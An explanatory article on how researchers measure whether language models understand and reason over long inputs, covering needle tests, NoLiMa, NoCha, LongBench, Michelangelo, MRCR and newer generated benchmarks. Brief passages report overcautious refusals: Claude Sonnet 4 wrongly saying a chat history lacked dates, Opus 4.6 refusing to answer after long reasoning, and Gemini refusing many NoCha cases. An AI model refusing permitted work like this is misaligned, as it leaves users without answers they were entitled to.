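# How well language models understand and reason over long texts

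## The difference between finding a fact and understanding a text

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Long-context understanding is their ability to answer questions about a very long input and to reason over it. The input may be a novel, a set of contracts, the code of a large program or a conversation that has run for weeks. Developers state how much text their models accept, and since 2023 researchers have built many tests, or benchmarks, to measure how much of that text the models can use. Models often can't use all the text they accept, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

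### Tokens, context windows and attention

Models read text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own answer. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 96,000 words, the length of a full novel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, are now common, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists that size for most of the company's recent models. The window is separate from the much larger body of text the model was trained on; Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working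 memory.

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Transformers draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each token, the model computes a relevance score for every token before it. It turns these scores into weights that add up to one, then mixes in information from the earlier positions in proportion to the weights. A sentence on page 3 can therefore directly influence a word on page 300. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, as the primer *Context Engineering* notes, so a text of 128,000 tokens contains about eight billion pairs. Because the weights must add up to one, any weight given to an added passage is unavailable to the relevant one.

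### Retrieval and comprehension

Suppose that at the start of a story, Ines hides the key to a boathouse in the blue teapot on her kitchen shelf while her brother Tomas watches. Tomas leaves for the city that afternoon. Two hundred pages later, Ines has forgotten about the key and lends the teapot to her neighbour Ruth. On the last page, Tomas comes home and wants to go rowing.

Retrieval means finding a fact that the text states in one place. "What did Ines hide in the blue teapot?" is a retrieval question, because one sentence contains the answer and most of the question's words. Comprehension means answering from facts that a reader must combine, track through changes or infer. "Whose house is the key in at the end?" is harder because no sentence puts the key in Ruth's house, and a reader has to join two passages that are two hundred pages apart. "Where will Tomas look for the key?" is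 harder still. He will look on the kitchen shelf, but only because he saw the hiding place, was away when the teapot moved, and heard nothing about it afterwards. One line in a letter telling him about the move would change the answer, so a careful reader has to check everything in between. Fiction.LiveBench and LongBench v2 test comprehension with questions that people wrote about real stories and documents, while Michelangelo tests it with texts that a program generates.

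A model can find the relevant facts in a text and still fail to use them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and inserted filler between the facts of each problem and the question about them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions without error, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2% compared with the short versions.

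### The needle test

The best-known test of long inputs, "needle in a haystack", measures only retrieval. The tester hides one fact (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model for it, then repeats this with the needle at other depths and with haystacks of other lengths. In 2023, Greg Kamradt published the version that made the test popular, using essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, the blogger nrehiew shows a typical example from RULER, a later family of such tests. A sentence in the middle of an essay on founding companies in a bad economy says that the "special magic number" for XXX is 12345, and the question asks for the special magic number for XXX.

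Models soon scored close to 100%, and developers published the all-green charts as evidence that the whole window worked. A perfect score does show that the model can reach every position in its window, which early long-context models could not always do, but it shows little else. The question repeats the needle's words, so the model can find the needle just by matching words. The needle is also unrelated to the text around it, which *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) lists among the reasons it is easy to find. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) adds that needle tasks are local, meaning that the rest of the haystack no longer matters once the model has located the needle. In the boathouse story, the question about what Ines hid is this kind of task. Failing the needle test reveals a weakness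 in a model, but passing it doesn't show whether the model could answer the questions about Ruth and Tomas.

### NoLiMa: the needle test without shared words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the success came from matching words. It kept the haystack and the single needle but used questions that share almost no words with the needle. One needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model must connect the two using its general knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. A two-step version asks who has been to the state of Saxony. Other questions require common sense, such as asking who cannot eat fish when the needle mentions a vegan guest.

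The set contains 58 pairs of questions and needles. The team built the haystacks by joining short random snippets from ten books, after removing sentences that might suggest a wrong answer. They placed each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, for 7,540 trials at every length. They computed a base score for each model from texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, taking the best result for each question, to separate the difficulty of the questions from the effect of length. They defined a model's effective context length as the longest input at which it still reached 85% of its base score.

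All 13 models claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them fell below half their base score. GPT-4o, the strongest, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also stayed above half its base score, but only barely. The table shows how scores change with length for five models, including GPT-4.1, which was tested later.

| Model | Base score | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | Effective length |
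|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 79.8% | 16K |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 69.7% | 8K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 75.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% | 48.2% | 2K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% | 51.8% | 43.2% | 2K |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 45.7% | 29.8% | 4K |

A control experiment links the decline to the lack of shared words between question and text. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 98.5% of questions that named the Semper Opera House directly, as an ordinary needle test would, compared with 56.2% of the one-step questions and 25.9% of the two-step questions. Shared words can also mislead a model. When the team added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as one mentioning a newspaper article about Dresden, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

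Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also did worse on longer texts. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1 fell from a base score of 99.9% to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. But these models had only 1,536 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which is very little by later standards, so the result probably understates what o1 could do.

All of these results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. The results are evidence about the needle test but a poor guide to current models. The effect still appears in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B drops from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000 on the same benchmark. NoLiMa is also a modest test of comprehension. It requires an inference, but all the relevant information in the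 text is in one sentence, and the model doesn't have to track any changes in the story.

### How to read a length curve

A length curve plots a model's score on a task against the length of the input. Its left end shows how well the model does the task on short inputs, and its slope shows how much the score drops as the input grows. Models can rank differently on these two measures. In the table above, Llama 3.1 70B starts seven points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is six points behind at 4,000 tokens, and leads again by 32,000. A single effective length doesn't show these changes in rank, and it depends on the chosen threshold. GPT-4o needed 84.4% to pass and scored 81.6% at 16,000 tokens, so a slightly lower threshold would have doubled its effective length.

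A falling curve can mean that the model copes badly with long text. Du and colleagues have the cleanest evidence of this, because in one experiment they added only blank space. The effect varied widely. With 30,000 blanks in the middle, GPT-4o lost one percentage point on exam questions and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, while Gemini improved on school mathematics. Chroma, which sells search software for AI applications, tested 18 models for *Context Rot* (2025) and found that they became less reliable as the text got longer, even on simple tasks.

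Two experiments suggest that longer texts reduce accuracy both by adding passages that compete for the model's attention and by increasing the distance between the question and the information needed to answer it. Modarressi and colleagues kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens, at a fixed distance from the question, and lengthened the text before it. Llama 3.3 70B still got worse on two-step questions, which fits the idea that extra passages compete for attention. Du and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the filler, leaving only the greater distance between problem and question, and accuracy still fell. Neither experiment explains the internal mechanism.

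Often, though, the question gets harder as the text gets longer. A longer text contains more candidates to reject, and in some tests every added line is one more change to track. Jain and Velingker varied the difficulty while keeping the length fixed. Their task gives the model a list of random letter strings and asks for five neighbours in alphabetical order. When they used shorter strings, the list grew from about 26,000 entries to 60,000 while the input stayed at 128,000 tokens, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. A plot of score against length would not show this drop. The arrangement of the text mattered just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 97% of the basic problems. It solved 1% when eight distractors (near-copies of the answer with one pair out of order) were scattered through the list, and 98% when the same kind of distractors were grouped beside the answer.

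The limit on the model's output also affects its score. GPT 5.4 reached its 92% with a limit of 128,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, but scored 62% on the same task with a limit of 16,000. Harder or longer problems require more reasoning, and a model that runs out of tokens before it finishes fails for a reason largely unrelated to how well it reads.

Scores may also fall as texts get longer because the model never received the whole text. If a book is longer than the model's context window, the tester has to leave it out or cut it, and a cut can remove the passage a question is about. In *HELM Long Context*, a public ranking of models on long inputs, Mai and Attia avoided this by dropping every input over 128,000 tokens. But they counted each word separated by spaces as a token, so their longest texts come to about 170,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. That still fitted the smallest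 window in their comparison, 300,000 tokens, but would have overflowed many windows sold as 128K. Labels such as "128K" are therefore only roughly comparable between tests. Everyday experience with chatbots is an even weaker guide, because the software may summarise the early part of a long conversation once the window fills up, as Anthropic's does, so a detail that seems forgotten may no longer be in the input.

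### Guessing and memory

A score means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. Mai and Attia print a sample question about which of four dinosaur species attacked a character in a novel. Guessing gets 25% of such questions right, and 50% of true-or-false questions. When a model has to write out a name, as in NoLiMa, the chance level is close to zero. A model that drops from 85% to 40% on four-option questions has gone from 80% to 20% of the distance between chance and a perfect score. That is a steeper fall than the raw scores suggest, since the model kept almost half of its original score.

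A model may also answer from memory. Language models learn from famous novels and from summaries and essays about them, so a model can know how a book ends without reading the copy in its window. The length curve then stays high and flat even though the model is not relying on the text. The dinosaur question comes from ∞Bench, a collection of long-text tasks in which the main characters are renamed to try to prevent this. But new names do little to disguise a book. Another sample is the opening of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* with Mrs Ramsay renamed Mrs Bronwyn, and the prose is still recognisably Woolf's. GPT-4.1 scored 97% on the multiple-choice questions about novels in Mai and Attia's ranking, but that score alone does not show how many of its correct answers came from reading.

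The simplest check is to ask the same questions without giving the model the book. Any score above chance then comes from memory or from clues in the wording of the questions. Test builders can also make memory useless, as NoLiMa does by placing invented needles in shuffled snippets. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the NoLiMa design by requiring models to cite the needle that supports their answer. In some trials, the text contains a statement that contradicts common knowledge, which shows when a model is relying on what it learned in training.

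## Questions written by people about novels and documents

A direct way to test comprehension is to have someone read a long text and write questions about it. These questions can test whether a model understands motives, hints and lies, which it doesn't need to understand to find a sentence hidden in the text. But they take a long time to write, so the tests are often small. Because a novel's length is fixed, test builders also need a way to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions.

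### Fiction.LiveBench

Fiction.LiveBench tests models on 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a website where writers share and discuss their work. According to the research group Epoch AI, the questions require theory of mind (working out what each character knows and believes), understanding the order of events, and inferring what the text only implies.

Each story comes in several versions, from the original to one cut nearly as short as possible. Every version keeps the key details, and the model gets the same question with each, so its performance can be compared across lengths. But shortening a story also removes subplots and minor characters, and with them many of the wrong answers a model might give. The comparison therefore combines the effect of length with the effect of distractors.

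In 2025, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to score 100% with texts of 128,000 tokens, The Decoder reported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, and the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini scored far lower. The Decoder later reported a comparison with the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on texts of up to 192,000 tokens. o3 scored 100% up to 8,000 tokens, but its scores fluctuated at 16,000 and 60,000 and fell sharply at 192,000. Gemini's score dipped slightly at 8,000 but was still above 90% at 192,000.

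o3's collapse may have little to do with reading. Its context window holds 200,000 tokens, including its reasoning and its answer, so a text of 192,000 tokens leaves only about 8,000 for both. Gemini's window holds a million, so it had plenty of room. By the same token, the test covered less than a fifth of Gemini's window and says nothing about the rest. Both models are about a year and a half old, and their developers have since replaced them.

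### The margin of error of a small test

On a 36-question test, each question is worth 2.8 percentage points, and a different set of equally hard questions would give a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90%, that is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/36) = 0.098, or about 10 points, so the model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be between 80% and nearly 100%. The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives a margin of zero. An exact calculation puts the lower limit for a perfect score at about 90%.

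The lead of o3 over Gemini at 128,000 tokens is weak evidence that it is the better model. No whole number of correct answers out of 36 gives 90.6%, but 29 out of 32 does, so the score at this length is probably based on 32 questions. If so, the two models differed on only three. If they were equally good, all three differences would still favor the same one a quarter of the time. A dip at a single point on the curve may likewise be due to one or two questions.

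### NoCha: pairs of claims about whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* introduced NoCha, a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 complete novels. The team chose mostly recent books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024, so that models would be unlikely to know them from training. The books average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000. To avoid paying people to read, the team recruited 23 people who had already read recent novels. For each pair, a reader wrote a true claim and a false one about the same event or character.

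NoCha's website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is actually the cure for a poisoning, and a reader who misses this has no good way to choose between the claims.

The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%, because each guess has a one in two chance of being right. A model that judges 75% of single claims correctly would get about 56% of pairs right (0.75 × 0.75) if its errors were independent. GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 study, scored close to 56% on pairs. The table shows the scores of all six closed models.

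| Model | Pairs | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |

These models did not all judge the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models' context windows and the Gemini models refused about 48% of cases, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six judged, the models ranked in the same order.

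Human readers judged 97.4% of 152 single claims correctly. The fair comparison is with GPT-4o's 76.7% accuracy on single claims, not its 55.8% on pairs. Human readers would have judged both claims correctly in about 95% of pairs if their errors were independent.

The counts behind the table show that GPT-4o got both claims right in 344 of 617 pairs and both wrong in only 15. In the other 258, it gave the same verdict to two contradictory claims, so it missed the detail that separated the claims far more often than it reversed them. Ordinary true-or-false scoring would have given it half credit for each of those 258 pairs. Scoring by pair also means a model can do worse than the 25% expected from random guessing, because a model that calls every claim true gets half the claims right but none of the pairs. All five open models in the study scored below 25%.

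Four of the six closed models strongly favoured "false", and one of their mistakes suggests a reason. A true claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* describes a ghost as benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the rest of the claim but judged the whole claim false because the book never explicitly calls the ghost benevolent. She comforts and protects the heroine throughout, and the model had found these events but did not draw the obvious conclusion from them.

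The models sometimes based correct verdicts on a misreading of the book. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read themselves. For claims the models judged correctly, the share of explanations containing errors was 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case GPT-4o supported a correct verdict with a quotation that doesn't appear in the book.

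### Sentences, passages and whole books

For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book it takes to check the claims. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these pairs, 39.7% required a longer passage, and 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The closed models averaged 59.8% on the sentence-level pairs, 47.6% on the passage-level pairs and 41.6% on the whole-book pairs.

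The direction of this gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the sentence-level group contains only 15 pairs. Six models answering the same 15 pairs provide much less information than answers to 90 different pairs would. The low score on this group also shows that ordinary needle tests are much easier, since another version of GPT-4 Turbo found every needle in such a test at 128,000 tokens.

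A further experiment isolated the effect of added text by giving models the same claims about individual stories in four collections, with either the one relevant story (about 21,000 tokens on average) or the whole collection (about 129,000). Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the full collection. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but still substantial drops, and the Gemini models were fairly robust. All of the models also made many mistakes with the single story, so the added text explains only some of their errors.

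Since extra text can hurt, a model can do nearly as well reading part of a book as reading all of it. GPT-4o got 49.7% of pairs right when given only 50 excerpts selected by keyword search, which together made up about 17% of a book on average. No other model scored that high with the full text. With the excerpts, GPT-4o did best on sentence-level pairs (73.3%) and much worse on whole-book pairs (41.4%).

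The closed models also did better on some kinds of book than others, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction. In speculative fiction, the rules of the world are in the book itself, so general knowledge helps less. Length doesn't explain this ranking, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones.

NoCha's claims are hard partly because people wrote them. *CLIPPER* (2025) automatically generated 1,000 similar pairs about 53 books and describes NoCha's as much harder to verify. The NoCha team keeps most of its pairs private for copyright reasons and to keep developers from training on them. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the test on a new model.

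The cost of human annotation also limits how many novels such a test can include. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) instead used methods from computational literary studies. It asked models to report a novel's plot, how its story world is configured and how much time passes. None of the seven leading models tested kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. The difference in tasks may explain why o3 nonetheless got a perfect score on Fiction.LiveBench at twice that length. A Fiction.LiveBench question directs the model to one part of the plot, whereas working out the elapsed time requires adding up clues from the entire book. The finding also probably describes models from spring 2025 or earlier, since Hamilton and colleagues had already reported it in May 2025.

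### LongBench v2 and its length groups

The original LongBench (2023) was a collection of tasks in English and Chinese that drew on existing datasets. Its successor, *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), consists of 503 new four-option multiple-choice questions. Nearly 100 highly educated people wrote them about documents, long dialogues, code and tables. The texts range from 8,000 to two million words.

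Human experts with search tools answered 53.7% of the questions correctly under a 15-minute limit, though the texts could take days to read. In 8% of cases they said they didn't know, and guessing would have raised their score by about two points. Their score is a very different standard from the 97.4% on NoCha, where the readers had finished the book. A model that scores higher than these experts has outperformed people who only had time to skim.

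OpenAI's o1-preview was the first to do so, with 57.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best score listed, 63.3%, but the newest models on the leaderboard date from July 2025, so we can infer little from the leaderboard about the best models of late 2026.

The leaderboard also divides the questions by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.2% on short texts (up to 32,000 words), 56.3% on medium ones (up to 128,000) and 71.0% on long ones. Its scores don't fall steadily with length because the mix of tasks differs between the groups, as Bai and colleagues note. The human scores confirm this. People got 47.2% on short texts, 59.1% on medium and 53.7% on long, although longer texts are harder to get through in the 15 minutes they had.

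Another result shows that the long group is a poor test of whole-text reading. Every text in that group has at least 128,000 words, too many to fit in DeepSeek-R1's window of 128,000 tokens. The model still scored 59.3% on the group, slightly above its overall score. Many of those questions must therefore be answerable from part of the text, or from general knowledge and the wording of the options. The groups are still useful for comparing two models on the same questions.

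### LongBench Pro and AA-LCR

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evens out the mix of tasks across lengths. For each of 25 tasks, it includes five samples in English and five in Chinese at each of six lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, for a total of 1,500 samples. The documents still differ from one length to the next, so comparisons across lengths are less controlled than in Fiction.LiveBench.

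Five leading models drafted these questions and answers, and human annotators checked them, chose the best and corrected mistakes. In an audit of 300 samples, 97.3% had fully correct answers. The same five models were among the 46 tested and took five of the top six places. They were probably the strongest models anyway, but drafting the questions may also have given them an advantage.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 73.4 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5 with 72.6. Most models did worse on longer texts, but Gemini's score fell only from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. With 250 samples at each length, a drop of that size could be due to chance. Some weaker models declined partly because the testers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window, so models with windows of 128,000 tokens were never given all of the longest texts.

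The gap between local and whole-text questions also appeared here, on far more samples than in NoCha. Leading models scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that require evidence from across the document than on tasks that depend on one part of it. They averaged above 80 on retrieving passages and ordering events, but below 49 on finding contradictions and tracking people and commitments through a long dialogue. The tasks use different scoring rules, so these averages are only roughly comparable.

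AA-LCR tests the kind of reading that office work involves. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, hired students to write 100 questions about sets of company reports, legal documents and similar material. Each set has about 100,000 tokens, and each answer requires information from more than one document. When AA-LCR launched in August 2025, o3 had the highest score at 69%, followed by Grok 4 at 68% and a version of Qwen3 at 67%. Human testers typically scored 40–60% on their first attempt, although for each question at least one tester found the right answer.

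The students who wrote AA-LCR's questions could try them on three weaker models, including GPT-4o mini, and were told to write questions that those models would fail. This selection partly explains low scores for models of that class. All the texts are of similar length, so AA-LCR cannot show how performance changes with length.

The table applies the formula for the margin of error to a leading score on each test.

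| Test | Questions behind the score | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction.LiveBench at 128K | 36 or fewer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.6% | ±10 points |
| AA-LCR | 100 | o3, 69% | ±9 |
| LongBench v2 | 503 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.3% | ±4 |
| NoCha | 617 pairs | GPT-4o, 55.8% | ±4 |
| LongBench Pro | 1,500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.4 | ±2 |

The top three models on AA-LCR are thus statistically tied. The true margins of error are somewhat wider than these when several questions share a text. NoCha, for example, has about 15 pairs per book, and a model that misunderstands one book can fail many of its pairs.

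### Long-text ability and general ability

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *100-LongBench* that a single score on a long-text test combines how well a model handles length with how good it is at the task generally. Adding more questions would not separate the two. A model may lead the ranking because it reasons better or knows more about finance, in which case it would lead by as much if every text were two pages long.

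Results on the other benchmarks support this objection. On LongBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 25 points short of a perfect score at 8,000 tokens and 28 points short at 256,000, so nearly all of its lost points have little to do with length. On LongBench v2, it led the small model Llama 3.1 8B by 33 points both overall and on the short texts alone. Letting a model reason before answering can also change its score greatly without changing its context window. Claude Sonnet 4's score on LongBench Pro rose from 56.1 to 69.9 with reasoning.

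Yang and colleagues also object that the texts in benchmarks such as the original LongBench have fixed lengths, so users can't find the length at which a model begins to fail. Their benchmark uses realistic tasks with adjustable lengths, and a metric that separates a model's baseline ability from its performance on long texts. NoLiMa's base score serves the same purpose. Separating the two matters most when testing whether a new training method has improved a model's handling of long texts. A lawyer choosing a model to read contracts may reasonably prefer the raw score, since a wrong answer does the same harm whether the model lost track of the text or didn't understand the law.

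## Generated tests in which length can be controlled

A program can generate a test text of any length along with the correct answer, so nobody has to read the text. The text can't have been in any model's training data, and the tester can vary length and difficulty independently. But most of these tests use lists, logs and stock conversations instead of natural prose, so good results on them don't show that a model can follow a novel.

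### Michelangelo and its hidden structures

Google DeepMind's Michelangelo (2024) uses generated texts that build up a structure piece by piece among irrelevant material. The model has to recover that structure before it can answer. Kiran Vodrahalli, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that models can often solve supposed reasoning tests with a mixture of retrieval and knowledge from training. Because Michelangelo's texts are generated, knowledge from training doesn't help, and the hidden structure is meant to make retrieval insufficient.

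Michelangelo has three tasks. In Latent List, the model reads a long series of Python operations on a list, some of them irrelevant or redundant, and works out the list's final state. If a program starts with the list 4, 7, then adds 9, removes 4 and reverses the list, the result is 9, 7, though that list appears nowhere in the program. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) asks the model to reproduce one particular piece of a long conversation that contains many similar pieces. IDK ("I don't know") asks multiple-choice questions about a long story. When the story doesn't contain the answer, the model should say that it doesn't know.

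Latent List separates length from difficulty by keeping the number of relevant operations fixed and making up the rest of the text with filler. But Chroma reports, with input from Vodrahalli, that scores fall more when the filler consists of pairs of operations that cancel out than when it consists of print statements. A model can easily skip a print statement, but it has to work out that two operations cancel.

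The DeepMind team tested ten models from 2024 on texts of up to a million tokens. Gemini models did best on MRCR, GPT models on Latent List and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on IDK, so the results don't support a single ranking of models by long-context ability. All ten did significantly worse as the reasoning became more complex.

### MRCR and GraphWalks

MRCR became the most widely used of the three tasks, partly because OpenAI released a public version in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* describes generated conversations in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks. One request is repeated two, four or eight times, and the model must reproduce a particular answer to it, such as the third poem about tapirs. Similar pieces, such as stories about tapirs and poems about frogs, serve as distractors.

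The test gets harder as the number of identical requests increases. A model that found every tapir poem but lost track of their order would pick the right one half the time with two requests, a quarter of the time with four and an eighth with eight. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 80% to around 50% when the test filled the model's full context window of a million tokens. If those figures come from the chart in OpenAI's announcement, which shows results for two requests, GPT-4.1 did about as well at full length as a model that guessed between the two poems.

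Scores from different developers may not be comparable. Mai and Attia found several versions of MRCR in use, and Google had reported results for Gemini 2.0 on an internal version that outsiders couldn't run.

MRCR is mainly a test of retrieval among distractors, and it is much harder than the plain needle test. The DeepMind researchers say it measures whether a model understands order in a text and can tell similar drafts apart, but Jain and Velingker's description of it as an advanced needle test fits better. The answer appears word for word in one place, and the model only needs to know a poem's form, subject and place in the sequence to find it. Counting to the third poem does require combining several passages, but a model could answer every question correctly without being able to infer where a character in a story will look for a key.

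OpenAI's GraphWalks fills the context window with a network of links between random codes and asks for all the codes a given number of steps from a starting point. OpenAI says a model could in theory solve MRCR, but not GraphWalks, by reading through the text once. A longer GraphWalks text also contains a larger network to search, so a drop in score can't be attributed to length alone.

### Longer texts, same question

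Chroma designed its study of 18 models to isolate the effect of length. It kept each question and its needle (the text that answers it) fixed and varied only the surrounding text, using eight lengths and 11 needle positions. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", Chroma wrote eight needles, some closer to its wording than others. The better models handled all of them in short texts. As the texts grew, scores fell faster for the needles that were less similar to the question, so the length must have caused the difference.

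Chroma then added distractors, such as a sentence about the best tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when it left the essays coherent. Chroma has no explanation for this.

In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. The model received either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model, including those that reasoned first, did better with the short version. The gap was widest for Claude models, which tended to reply that they couldn't answer. Asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. The same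 tendency may have helped an earlier Claude model score highest on IDK.

Chroma has a commercial interest in this result, because its search software reduces how much text models have to read. It has published its code, so others can check the findings. The chat comparison isolates the effect of length less well than the needle experiments do, because a model given the full history must find the relevant passages as well as use them.

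Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% across their tasks and models as inputs grew longer, even when the models could retrieve all the evidence. Much of the drop occurred at relatively short lengths. With about 7,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding three listed numbers fell by 59%, while its ability to recite the list fell by only 8%.

Their remedy supports the same conclusion. They had the model copy out the relevant passage, then gave it that passage in a new, short prompt. With 26,000 tokens of input, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics. The model could already find the information in the long input, but used it much better once the rest of the text was removed. GPT-4o gained at most about four percentage points on two sets of questions from RULER.

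The evidence for perfect retrieval is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Du and colleagues tested exact recitation only on the two small open models, because the closed models sometimes refused to recite. Their main experiments also stopped at about 30,000 tokens.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, cite this result and report a similar one at much shorter lengths. They took 200 questions from each of two older datasets and surrounded a passage containing the answer with unrelated text. When the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's score fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions that one passage can answer, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require combining several facts. The second drop may overstate the effect of length. The passage always contained the answer but not necessarily the other facts, so the model may sometimes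 have been guessing, and a guess is less likely to be right when added text supplies more possible answers.

### Harder questions, same length

PredicateLongBench, the benchmark by Jain and Velingker, keeps most of its generated lists at about 128,000 tokens and varies the difficulty along five axes. The first is the computation needed to check the words. Checking whether a word contains certain letters involves one word at a time, while checking alphabetical order involves comparing neighbours. The second is how much of the list the model must rule out. It can stop once it has found a run of five words in order, but to find the longest run it has to keep track of the longest so far and continue to the end. The other axes are the number of near-copies, whether they are scattered or grouped, and the number of entries in the list.

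The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models solved with high reasoning effort.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words in a row that contain given letters | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| The same, asking for all such runs, with near-matches added | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
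| Five in order within one of 20 lists, with decoys that straddle two lists | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Run in order, words from real documents | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| The same, with scattered near-copies | 49 | 36 | 11 |

Each figure is based on 100 examples, so chance cannot explain the collapses on the generated lists. But the scattered near-copies that made Opus 4.6's score collapse there lowered its score by only 12 points on word lists from real documents, and did not lower GPT 5.4's. Similar passages therefore probably harm a model reading ordinary text less than the largest drops suggest.

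Most failures occurred because the model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens. Even with a higher limit, GPT 5.4 did much worse on the harder variants than on the basic task. Jain and Velingker gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 64,000 tokens on five tasks it had failed to finish. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer. When models gave a wrong answer, even the first word was always wrong, so they had failed to find the right place rather than miscopied the text there. In their visible reasoning, some open models reached the right place, lost confidence and repeated the same line over and over.

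### LEAPS: tracking changes and learning patterns

Tests that involve searching a list don't measure whether a model can track changes, such as the boathouse key being moved. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests two abilities that need most or all of a long text. State tracking means starting from a known state, applying a series of changes in order and reporting the result. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples and predicting a new case.

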